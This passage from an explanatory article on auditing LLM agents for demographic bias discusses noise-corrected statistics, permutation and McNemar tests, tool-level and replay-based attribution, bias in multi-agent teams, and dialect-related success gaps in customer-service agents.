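A higher AFB-Score means less disparity. For Sonnet's direct hiring decisions, the largest flip rate against white-male-coded names was 16.7%, the score range was 5.62 points out of 100, and the widest action-rate gap was 14.6 points. Together, these give an AFB-Score of about 0.88. Morla and colleagues average the AFB-Score over the prompting conditions within a domain but not across domains, because a worse interest rate and a lower medical priority aren't comparable harms. They leave the information-request gap, which exists in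 only one condition, out of the AFB-Score.

### Why a six-group range looks like bias

Suppose a model's scores for one application vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the name has no effect. If the variation follows a normal distribution, two runs will differ by an average of 1.128 × 4 = 4.5 points. With six runs, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores will be 2.534 × 4 = 10.1 points. The gap is larger with six runs because each added run can fall outside the range of the earlier scores and widen it, but can't narrow it.

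An evaluator who measures noise by running the same application twice will get 4.5. If they then compare the six names and get 10.1, the names will seem to have 2.25 times as much effect as noise, even though they have no effect. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, taking a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

Decisions can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model accepts a weak applicant 10% of the time whatever the name. Two decisions will differ in 18% of pairs, while six decisions will include at least one disagreement in 47% of sets. An evaluator who counts each of those sets as a flip and uses the two-decision rate as the noise baseline will find 2.6 times as many flips as the baseline predicts, even though the name has no effect.

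The correction is to compare the range of six groups with the range of six noisy runs:

ratio = observed six-group range ÷ range expected from six runs with no group effect

The *noise floor* is the average range that noise alone would produce. Morla and colleagues estimated it from the repeated calls. They measured how far each score was from the average for the same profile and name, and put these deviations on a common scale. Then they drew six deviations at random, rescaled them to the noise level of the profile being tested, and took the range. They repeated this many times and averaged the ranges. An evaluator could instead multiply the average difference between two runs by 2.25, but this assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

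A ratio of 1 means that the six names differ no more than six repeats of one name would. Morla and colleagues count a spread as wider than noise only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1. They plotted the mismatched and corrected comparisons for 40 combinations of model, domain and condition, some with a smaller set of profiles. In the mismatched comparison, 32 combinations were above 1, compared with 10 in the corrected one. In most of those 10, the noise was so small that the ratio was unreliable.

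### Shuffling the names

The corrected ratio can still miss a small bias. If a model takes two points off every applicant from one group, the penalty hardly shows in a range of ten points. It does show in each group's average score across the sets, because the penalty falls on the same group every time.

A *permutation test* looks for this kind of consistency. Morla and colleagues average each group's scores over all the matched sets and subtract the lowest of the six averages from the highest. Then they shuffle the six group labels at random within each set and recalculate the gap, 10,000 times. If the names have no effect, the real labels are just one more random arrangement and their gap shouldn't stand out:

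p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + 10,000)

Labels are shuffled only within each set because a strong applicant will score well under any name. Shuffling them across sets would confuse differences between applicants with differences between groups.

The six-group range doesn't work in this test because shuffling never changes it. A set with scores of 70, 72, 74, 75, 78 and 80 has a range of 10 no matter which name goes with which score. Every shuffle would give the same result as the real data, so p would always be 1, even if the same group came last in every set.

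Averaging makes the test sensitive. With 24 sets, two runs of each and a standard deviation of 4 points per run, the noise in a group's average has a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √48 = 0.58 points. A consistent two-point penalty is more than three times that.

### Noise in the flip rate

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two members of the AgentFairBench team, measures how often an agent's decisions change when its input stays the same. The study used a clinical agent that makes five model calls to triage a patient, order tests, reassess after receiving fixed results, prescribe, and write up the case. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times. The main model, which their software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of runs with identical input.

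The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, where the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. These figures come from a different task, so they can't be subtracted from the call-centre flip rates of 5.4% to 13.0%. But they are large enough that flip rates of that size are hard to interpret without measuring the noise in the same system.

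Even with a measured noise floor, a flip rate is a poor detector of small biases. If an agent says yes with probability p under one name and q under another, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The formula averages the two names' noise floors (the bracketed terms) and adds the square of the name's effect, so a difference of 10 percentage points adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

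The refund agent shows how easily a demographic gap can be missed. Suppose it pays customers with one name 75% of the time and customers with another name 65% of the time. Two customers with different names will get different outcomes in 42.5% of pairs. But two identical customers would also get different outcomes in 37.5% of pairs at the higher rate and 45.5% at the lower one, so 42.5% looks like ordinary noise.

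Counting the flips in each direction works much better. Only the first customer gets the refund in about 26% of pairs, and only the second in about 16%. Noise alone would split these pairs evenly, and *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. The test needs only one run per name, but it can miss a bias that helps a group in some cases and hurts it in others.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting a noise floor for each type of decision and for both names, at the settings the real system will use. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the noise in three of the four models they ran locally, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave inconsistent results in 2.3% of pairs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found small changes between reruns at temperature zero, in 0.7% to 2.7% of test items. Perturbing the prompts produced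 more noise than rerunning them, so an evaluator who words the prompt differently for each group could mistake the effect of the wording for bias.

### Two wide spreads and four small orderings

Morla and colleagues report 34 combinations of model, domain and prompting condition. In 11, all on Llama, the model repeated itself so exactly that there was no usable noise floor. In the other 23, the corrected ratio ranged from 0.68 to 2.40, with a median of 0.88. The table shows the two combinations whose spread was wider than noise and the four that passed the permutation test. The p-values account for the 34 tests.

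| Model, domain and condition | Six-group range | Ratio to noise (95% interval) | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, step-by-step | 2.19 | 1.89 (1.46–3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 1.08 | 2.40 (1.22–13.83) | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 5.62 | 0.97 (0.86–1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 2.02 | 0.79 (0.70–0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated panel | 4.21 | 0.99 (0.88–1.15) | 0.011 |
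| Sonnet, hiring, simulated panel | 5.06 | 0.90 (0.77–1.12) | 0.042 |

In the top two rows, scores varied more between names than between repeats, but no group consistently scored higher or lower. Morla and colleagues call this scatter rather than disparity. But *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, argues that changing someone's score because of their name is arbitrary and harmful even if the changes have no overall direction, and that legal tests for unequal effects won't catch it. That seems right from the point of view of the applicant who loses out. Still, these two results are weak evidence that names changed the scores here, because Llama's scores varied a lot on some profiles and hardly at all on others, which makes the noise floor unstable. Morla and colleagues themselves suggest discounting both results.

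In each of the other four rows, white-male-coded names had the lowest average score, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. When asked to decide directly, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white-male-coded names and 64.6% of those with Black-female-coded names. This was the only one of the 34 combinations that fell below the four-fifths threshold.

The test shows that the groups differ but doesn't establish which one is lowest. Two of Haiku's hiring conditions narrowly missed significance. White-male-coded names ranked lowest in one and Black-male-coded names in the other, which had the study's largest gap between the highest and lowest groups, at 4.54 points.

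Morla and colleagues also split the hiring profiles into the original 12 and a later 12. White-male-coded names came last overall in both halves. The paper gives this a p-value of 0.028, which is 1/6 × 1/6, the chance that one particular group comes last twice. But nobody had predicted that white men would come last, so the relevant chance is that of any group coming last twice, which is 1 in 6. The direction is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for the next study to test, but not yet a firm finding.

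No result in lending or triage was statistically significant in the permutation test. The ratio did not rise steadily as the prompts called for more deliberation, although it jumped in Llama's lending decisions when the model could request information. Haiku requested more information about 16.7% of job applicants with Black-female-coded names and 8.3% of those with white-female-coded names, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.78).

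Eleven of the ratios were reliably below 1. If the noise is the same for every name, as the benchmark's statistical model assumes, a group effect can only widen the expected range. The calculated noise floor was therefore probably too high in those cases, which would make real differences harder to detect. Most of the eleven were in lending and triage, where scores run only from 1 to 5.

The AFB-Score does not correct for noise, so it favors consistent models. In direct hiring decisions, Morla and colleagues report a largest flip rate of 4.2% and a score range of 2.02 points for Llama, against 16.7% and 11.55 points for Haiku. Llama's lowest acceptance rate for any group was 97% of its highest, so its action-rate gap was at most about 3 points. These figures put Llama's AFB-Score at about 0.97 or higher and Haiku's at no more than 0.91. The AFB-Score therefore ranks Llama as fairer, even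 though the permutation test found a consistent group difference in Llama and none in Haiku, whose scores vary more from run to run.

### What the benchmark leaves out

AgentFairBench doesn't yet test agents at work, because every condition is a single model call. The "panel" is one model writing both sides of a debate, and a request for information gets no reply because no tool runs. The results cover decisions made under agent-like instructions, but measuring disparities in tool use needs a different kind of test. Morla and colleagues also stored only the decisions and scores, so nobody can check whether the reasoning differed between groups.

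The names suggest class and birthplace as well as race and gender. Ten volunteers rated all 30 names without seeing the profiles. They identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black-coded names to be of lower social class in 56% of ratings, compared with none for white-coded names. They took Hispanic-coded names to belong to people born abroad in 95% of ratings. A difference between groups could therefore reflect assumptions about class or immigration.

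Ease of pronunciation may also have influenced the results. The volunteers found white-male-coded names harder to say than those of most other groups, and Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest. When Morla and colleagues removed everyone named Schroeder, white-male-coded names still came last in three of the four significant results, which is mild evidence against pronunciation as the explanation.

Detecting small effects also takes many cases. Morla and colleagues simulated their test with one group's scores shifted by half the noise standard deviation, which would be two points in the earlier example. With 24 matched sets and two runs of each, the test would detect the shift only 66% of the time. Detecting it 97% of the time would take 50 sets with two runs or 36 sets with three. Lending and triage had only 12 sets each, so their null results are evidence against large biases but only weak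 evidence against moderate ones.

A clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that triage assigns priorities and doesn't turn patients away, so a yes-or-no decision to escalate doesn't match the real task. Haiku also escalated only 18.8% of the borderline patients, which leaves less room for a name to change the decision.

### Larger audits of single decisions

Other audits have used simpler decisions and far more cases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications, about a thousand times as many cases as AgentFairBench has in hiring. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded white or Black, and the model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

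GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. When its answers to a pair differed, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. For comparison, a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after correction for multiple tests. Most of the newer models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues tested only one older model, but they interpret these results as a reversal between generations of models.

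Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and was also among the models that gave white-male-coded names the lowest scores in AgentFairBench. This agreement makes the small AgentFairBench result more credible, at least for that model.

However, the direction of the difference can change with the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 3%. But the men's résumés also used words like "decisive", while the women's used words like "empathetic". Keita and colleagues then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as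 senior experts. Part of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives, so an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a name has to keep everything else the same.

In medicine, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and found no significant difference between patient groups in 1,386 comparisons, after correcting for multiple testing. To reduce noise, they compared patients under the same sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. The dose varied far more between models. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

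Their null result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but their first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Young and Matthews also describe a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and triage, as AgentFairBench does, and changed only the names. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

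### How realistic context changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple fairness test and fail a more realistic one. Their prompts told the models not to discriminate. When the prompts included little more than a résumé, four open-weights models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added the name and location of a real employer and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

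GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting when they had to answer just yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in this last test, so the researchers replaced it with an older version. The gaps in interview rates reached 12 points when averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions the researchers tried, and 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

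AgentFairBench's profiles are close to the simple version of this test. They name no employer and set no limit on how many people the model may accept, so a company can't assume that a small gap on the benchmark will stay small in its own hiring system. The same caution applies to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which found little or no average bias between groups when newer models had a clear job description, but warns that a lack of significant findings doesn't make the models neutral. A company could get a more relevant answer by running matched sets through its own system, with its real job descriptions, instructions and acceptance rate.

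Such a test should also include cues other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) offers a way to test many such cues by adding subtle social and cultural markers to an anonymous résumé and having a model compare the result with the unmarked original. Each comparison runs twice with the order reversed, because a model may choose whichever résumé comes first. If the markers have no effect, the marked résumé should be chosen half the time.

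## Finding where in a multi-step run a disparity arises

The audits described so far compare final decisions. An agent that uses tools reaches its decision through several steps, and unequal treatment at one step can offset unequal treatment at another. Suppose the refund agent's search tool finds the receipt for 90% of entitled customers in group A but only 80% in group B, and nobody gets a refund unless the tool finds their receipt. The model then approves 80% of the group A customers whose receipts were found and 90% of those in group B. Both groups end up with a refund rate of 72%, so an audit of outcomes finds no disparity. If a developer later improves the search tool so that it finds 90% of receipts for both groups, group B's refund rate rises to 81% while group A's stays at 72%, because the model treats group A more strictly.

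Developers also can't identify the cause of an outcome gap from the gap alone. If 81% of group A and 72% of group B get refunds, the search tool may work less well for group B, or the model may judge group B's requests more strictly. A developer who assumes the wrong cause will try to fix a component that isn't responsible for the gap.

### Three places to look in a chest X-ray agent

*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) looks for disparities within runs of MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Its language model (the "driver") chooses among six kinds of tool, including a classifier that names likely diseases, a segmentation tool that outlines parts of the image, and a grounding tool that locates a described finding.

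They measure three things besides the final answers. For each tool, they take only the runs in which the agent used it and compare accuracy between groups:

tool-exposure gap(tool) = accuracy for group 1, given that the agent used the tool − accuracy for group 2, given the same

For the order of the tools, they estimate how often the agent goes from tool i to tool j in each group, and subtract one group's table of probabilities from the other's:

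p(i, j; g) = P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group g)

transition gap(i, j) = p(i, j; group 1) − p(i, j; group 2)

In this invented example with two tools, each cell gives the probability for group A and then for group B. Each group's probabilities add up to 100% across a row.

| Current step | Classifier next | Segmentation next | Answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
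| Classifier | 0% / 0% | 30% / 60% | 70% / 40% |
| Segmentation | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The groups differ only after the classifier, where the agent goes on to segmentation 30% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, a transition gap of −30 percentage points. As a result, the agent uses segmentation in 44% of group A's runs (20% + 80% × 30%) and 68% of group B's. A table like this records only the current tool, so it can't show whether the agent's choice also depended on something earlier in the run.

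Finally, Xu and colleagues compare the text of the agent's answers. For any feature f of the text, they subtract the lowest group average from the highest:

text gap = highest group average of f − lowest group average of f

The features are a quality score from a second language model (whose reliability is a separate problem), the number of hedging words such as "may" and "possibly", and the number of demographic terms such as "elderly".

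### What the audit found

Xu and colleagues ran the agent with five driver models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemini 3 Flash. They used two datasets. ChestAgentBench has 2,500 questions drawn from 675 clinical cases. MIMIC-FairnessVQA, which they built, has 2,000 questions about 400 X-ray studies, balanced by sex and by age (under 60, or 60 and over). Every question has six options, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 69%.

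The largest gap in equalized odds was 20.79%, between younger and older patients on ChestAgentBench with Qwen3-VL as the driver. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.91% to 33.72%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the same questions differed by only 2.1 points between the age groups.

It is also unclear what the 20.79% means. Equalized odds was designed for decisions with a favourable outcome, such as a refund, and Xu and colleagues give no formula for questions with six options. If they compared the groups option by option, as their notation suggests, the result depends partly on whether the right answer was labelled C or D, which neither benefits nor harms a patient.

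The gaps conditional on tool use were much larger. On ChestAgentBench, segmentation had the largest gaps, reaching 50 percentage points, while those for the classifier and the grounding tool stayed near zero. On the other dataset, the visualizer had the largest gaps. The 50-point figure has no reported interval or run count. It is also the largest of up to 120 comparisons (six tools, five drivers, two patient characteristics and two datasets). If the agent used segmentation for only four men and four women, answering correctly for all four in one group and two in the other would produce a 50-point gap.

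In the transition tables, differences by sex were larger than differences by age. On MIMIC-FairnessVQA, for example, the agent returned to the classifier after using the visualizer more often when the patient was male. The tables show averages over the five drivers, with no test of whether the differences exceed chance.

The text gaps varied greatly between drivers. With Qwen3-VL, answers on ChestAgentBench differed by an average of 5.3 hedging words between men and women, compared with less than 0.2 with most other drivers. But the interval is wide, from 0.04 to 14.4 words, which suggests that a few very long or repetitive answers account for most of the gap, especially since the measure doesn't adjust for answer length.

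### Why these gaps don't identify the cause

The three measures can't quite provide the "straightforward map from observed disparity to the agent stage most responsible" that Xu and colleagues describe. They are in different units (accuracy, probabilities and word counts), so they don't add up to the final gap, and nobody can use them to calculate how much each stage contributes. More seriously, the men and women in the data are different patients with different X-rays, and the two groups aren't matched.

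Conditioning on tool use makes this worse, because the agent chooses when to use a tool. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, with 50 easy and 50 hard cases in each group. The agent answers 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard cases correctly, regardless of the patient's sex or the tools it uses. It uses segmentation for 40 easy and 10 hard cases among the men, and for 10 easy and 40 hard cases among the women. In the runs with segmentation, accuracy is 82% for men and 58% for women, a tool-exposure gap of 24 points. Yet the tool works equally well for both sexes, and overall accuracy is 70% in each group.

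Xu and colleagues planned to guard against such confusion by also reporting how often the agent used each tool for each group, but the results omit these rates. The rates wouldn't have helped here, since the agent used segmentation for exactly half of each group. An evaluator would need to compare cases of similar difficulty or, better, the same case with only the patient's group changed.

Chance is a further problem. An absolute gap can't be negative, so noise alone keeps its average above zero. If true accuracy is 70% in both groups, the gap will average about 12 points with 20 runs per group and 1.6 points with 1,000. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summaries of group differences are biased upward in this way, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance between K groups, they give the exact amount:

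expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error of the K group results

Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an interval, doesn't solve the problem because it recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data, and each resample adds noise that pushes the groups further apart. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both the original noise and the noise from resampling. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant disparities, which disappeared after the correction.

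DUCX uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples, but in its text results at least one estimate lies outside its own interval. For Gemini 3 Flash on ChestAgentBench, the gap between the sexes in demographic terms is 0.01 per 100 answers, with an interval from 0.06 to 4.22. The overall accuracy gaps of two or three points also look much like chance. On MIMIC-FairnessVQA, Qwen3-VL was right 55% of the time and had a gap of 2.2 points by sex. Two groups of 1,000 questions with equal true accuracy would differ by about 1.8 points on average, and by more if answers about the same X-ray tend to be right or wrong together. For two groups, the simplest remedy is to keep the gap's plus or minus sign, so that its interval can include zero.

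Even a real difference in routing may be clinically justified. Older patients may have more findings on one image, which would give the agent a reason to call the grounding tool repeatedly. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), an Amazon framework for testing patient-facing health agents, relies on clinicians to judge whether disparities are clinically justified or reflect bias. For DUCX, a clinician would have to look at the X-rays as well as the transition table. The 50-point gap and the routing differences justify inspecting those runs, but they aren't yet evidence that segmentation or the driver is unfair to any patients.

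### Replaying a run with one input changed

An evaluator can test a suspected step directly by going back to it, changing only the demographic cue in its input, and letting the run continue. Morla and colleagues define the disparity of a component in this way:

component disparity = average difference between the action under group g and the action under the reference group, with everything else unchanged

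The difference can be a change in decision or score. It hasn't been calculated for separate components, so for demographic disparities this is still mostly a proposal. The tools exist, however, because developers already replay runs to find out why an agent failed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes that an evaluator can make at a chosen step: draw the agent's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the conversation so far, or switch to another model. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps everything before that point identical, and reruns the agent from there. In the refund example, an evaluator could keep the customer's name and replace the incomplete search result with a complete one. If the gap closes, the search tool was responsible for it.

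The replay needs a control for run-to-run variation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use what they call a paired placebo. When they test whether a corrected action rescues a failed run, they also replay the agent's original action from the same point, five times each, and subtract the success rates:

effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed

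For a disparity, the placebo would be a replay with the original name. Shah notes that rerunning from an early step also redraws every later decision, so a step with no influence can seem to matter. Replays with the original name redraw those decisions too, so on average the subtraction removes the effect of redrawing them.

Changing the name at one step can affect the outcome directly and by changing what the agent does later. The *direct effect* is what remains if the evaluator keeps all later steps as they were, and the *total effect* includes both influences. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how the two effects can differ in an artificial run where a retrieval step influences the outcome directly and through a later tool call. The tool call follows the retrieval 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. When Mahale reuses the original random draws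 in the replays, the retrieval has a total effect of exactly zero in those other 10% of runs, because its two influences cancel out. Its direct effect is 0.25 on an outcome scale from 0 to 1. A total effect of zero in a replay therefore doesn't prove that a step treats the groups alike. Measuring the direct effect also has a weakness, because it may force the agent into later actions that it would hardly ever have chosen after the change.

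Two steps can also cause harm only when both go wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund only if the search misses the receipt and the model also fails to ask for a copy. Repairing either step prevents the refusal, so testing them one at a time would assign each full responsibility. Shah divides the responsibility with the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of other steps that could be changed with it. In a simulated failure, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two equally responsible steps and about zero to an irrelevant one.

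Replaying a run requires detailed logs of the exact input to each step and every tool output, and Mahale adds the random draws. Even then, hosted models may not produce the same output each time, so Shah reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. Refunds, emails and other real actions must also run in a copy of the environment. In the X-ray case, an evaluator can easily change "male" to "female" in the text but can't easily make the same change in the image, so the replay would miss any bias that enters through the image.

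### Disparities in teams of agents

When several agents discuss a case or pass it along a chain, their interaction may create bias that testing each agent alone won't reveal. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, looked for this in credit scoring and in predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They built 20 teams of three different models, which debated each case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. In one income-prediction team, the members' accuracy gaps between men and women were 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone. The team's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the form of the debate. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members had alone.

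Debate usually made little difference. The median change in the accuracy gap was a fall of 3% for income and 8% for credit, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap rose by at least 38% and 45%. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from its members, and they report increases of up to tenfold, but that figure is misleading because it comes from dividing by very small gaps. One team's gap in predictive value was 0.256, about 11 times that of its member Grok 4 (0.023) but smaller than that of another member, Claude Sonnet 4 (0.277).

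The study's test sets were also small, with 488 people for income and 763 for credit, and it reports no confidence intervals. If the 488 were half men and half women, the rise from 0.115 to 0.133 would mean about four more errors in one group. The study is weak evidence that debate creates bias, though it does give good reason to test whole teams.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) reports a steadier pattern. Agents had to divide 100% of a preference among three people who differed in age, sex and race, for instance to decide who should get a visa. Each agent read the earlier agents' reasons. The preferences became more lopsided along the chain for all eight models, and more elaborate networks didn't prevent it. However, the study counts any departure from an equal three-way split as bias, so a team that becomes more decisive looks more biased. The prompts also told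 agents to consider age, race and gender. In one chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the final choices did favour particular groups, namely younger, female and Black people.

Stereotyped answers can spread in a similar way. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave teams of four agents questions whose correct answer was "unknown", and tracked when a stereotyped answer first appeared and how many agents adopted it. Most new stereotyped answers appeared in the first exchange. When agents represented the social groups in the question and competed with each other, GPT-4.1-mini teams stayed free of stereotypes in only 27% of conversations on the BBQ test, against 86% for a single agent. When agents cooperated and represented no group, the figure was 93% for both teams and single agents. The roles and rules mattered far more than the presence of other agents. A team's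 conversation counts as free of stereotypes only if all four agents' answers are, which gives a team more chances to fail.

The clearest example of a joint effect comes from bias that researchers planted. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly instructed agents to favour girls or boys when predicting which students would fail a mathematics course. They measured the shift from the same system's results without the instruction:

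bias shift = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

One of their systems had an agent that explained patterns in the data, an agent that made predictions, and a judge that stepped in only when the prediction disagreed with an ordinary statistical model. With Gemini 3, instructing one agent at a time to favour girls produced shifts of 0.103, 0.077 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Instructing all three at once produced a shift of 0.366, probably because a neutral judge can overrule a biased prediction, while a biased judge has few chances to intervene unless biased predictions create disagreements. Replaying one component at a time would badly underestimate this combined effect. But the joint shift doesn't always exceed the sum of the individual ones. In a simpler system without the judge, it was 0.497 against a sum of 0.704, and the shifts with GPT-5.4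 were small in most conditions.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, come closest to locating a disparity that nobody planted. They took 120 real emergency-department cases, changed only the patient's stated race, and ran teams of five agents with five models and four patterns of communication. The agents first assessed the patient independently, then debated for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. In all 20 combinations of model and pattern, the team gave the Black version of the patient more urgent care on average, as the agents had done alone. The gaps were small, at most 0.069 of a level on a five-level urgency scale, or about one patient in 15 moved by one level. Their direction was consistent, though: over three runs of each combination, 57 gaps favoured Black patients, three were zero and none went the other way. (All 60 runs used the same 120 cases,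 so they aren't 60 independent confirmations.)

Wang and colleagues then reran only the final step with every mention of race removed from its input. The gap remained, because race had already affected the urgency levels and test orders that the agents passed on. This was effectively a component replay, and it ruled out the final step's reading of the patient's race as the main source. An audit of that step alone would have found nothing wrong. They also changed the patient's sex and read the intermediate rounds. In teams that communicated through a central agent, a gap between men and women could appear during the discussion and disappear by the final decision.

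## Fairness to an agent's users and to people affected by what it builds

Audits that swap names, such as AgentFairBench, test how an agent treats the people it makes decisions about, such as job applicants. Agents also serve users, and an agent that succeeds less often at changing orders for speakers of one dialect gives them worse service, even if it never makes a judgement about them. An agent that writes software can also affect people it never deals with, such as patients whose skin cancer the software fails to detect.

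For users, the main metric is the success rate broken down by group:

success gap = success rate for users in group A − success rate for users in group B

This is close to equal opportunity, because each benchmark task has an outcome the user is entitled to. It is harder to measure because an evaluator can't change only a person's dialect, the way they can change only the name on an application. Evaluators can instead recruit real users from each group, who may differ in other ways too, or rewrite one request in several styles, which may not match how anyone writes.

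### Human customers on τ-bench's retail tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to replace τ-bench's simulated customer. Participants received written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and chatted with the agent until they thought they had finished. A run passed if the database matched the one correct end state and the agent had given all the information the task required.

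The researchers chose 18 of the 115 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and gave each participant two harder and two easier ones. They removed customers' names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that these details wouldn't influence how participants wrote. The American participants were white people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people.

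| Age of American participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |

The overall gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In their model, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, they were about 3.5 times as high. But the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, who accounted for 88 conversations. A rough 95% interval for the 18.7-point gap runs from about 6 to 31 points, so older AAVE speakers probably did worse, but how much worse is uncertain.

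In the other countries, where all participants were aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per group, a gap of less than about 11 points would usually not be significant, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate disadvantage.

The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The reason is less clear. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers, they attributed 62% of the failures to the customer, 24% to the agent and 11% to both. Customers in one group might, for example, leave out a condition in the instructions more often for reasons unrelated to dialect. The study also selected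 participants by race and dialect together, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Whatever the cause, the gap matters to a shop that deploys the agent, because a better agent might have asked about the missing condition.

### Evidence from newer agents

The agent in all these conversations was GPT-4o. The researchers chose it because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, and so could not have learned the tasks in training. It is now an old model, and current agents may not have the same 11-point gap.

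The closest newer test uses rewritten requests instead of human speakers. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-terra the same tasks in different wordings. In one set of tasks, the agent answered questions about an email archive. The other two sets, ToolTalk and WorkBench, required it to use tools. A program added grammatical features of four varieties of English to each request without changing names, dates and other essential details. Separately, a language model rewrote the requests in other styles, such as one that only hints at what the user wants.

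| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Indirect request | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal request | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |

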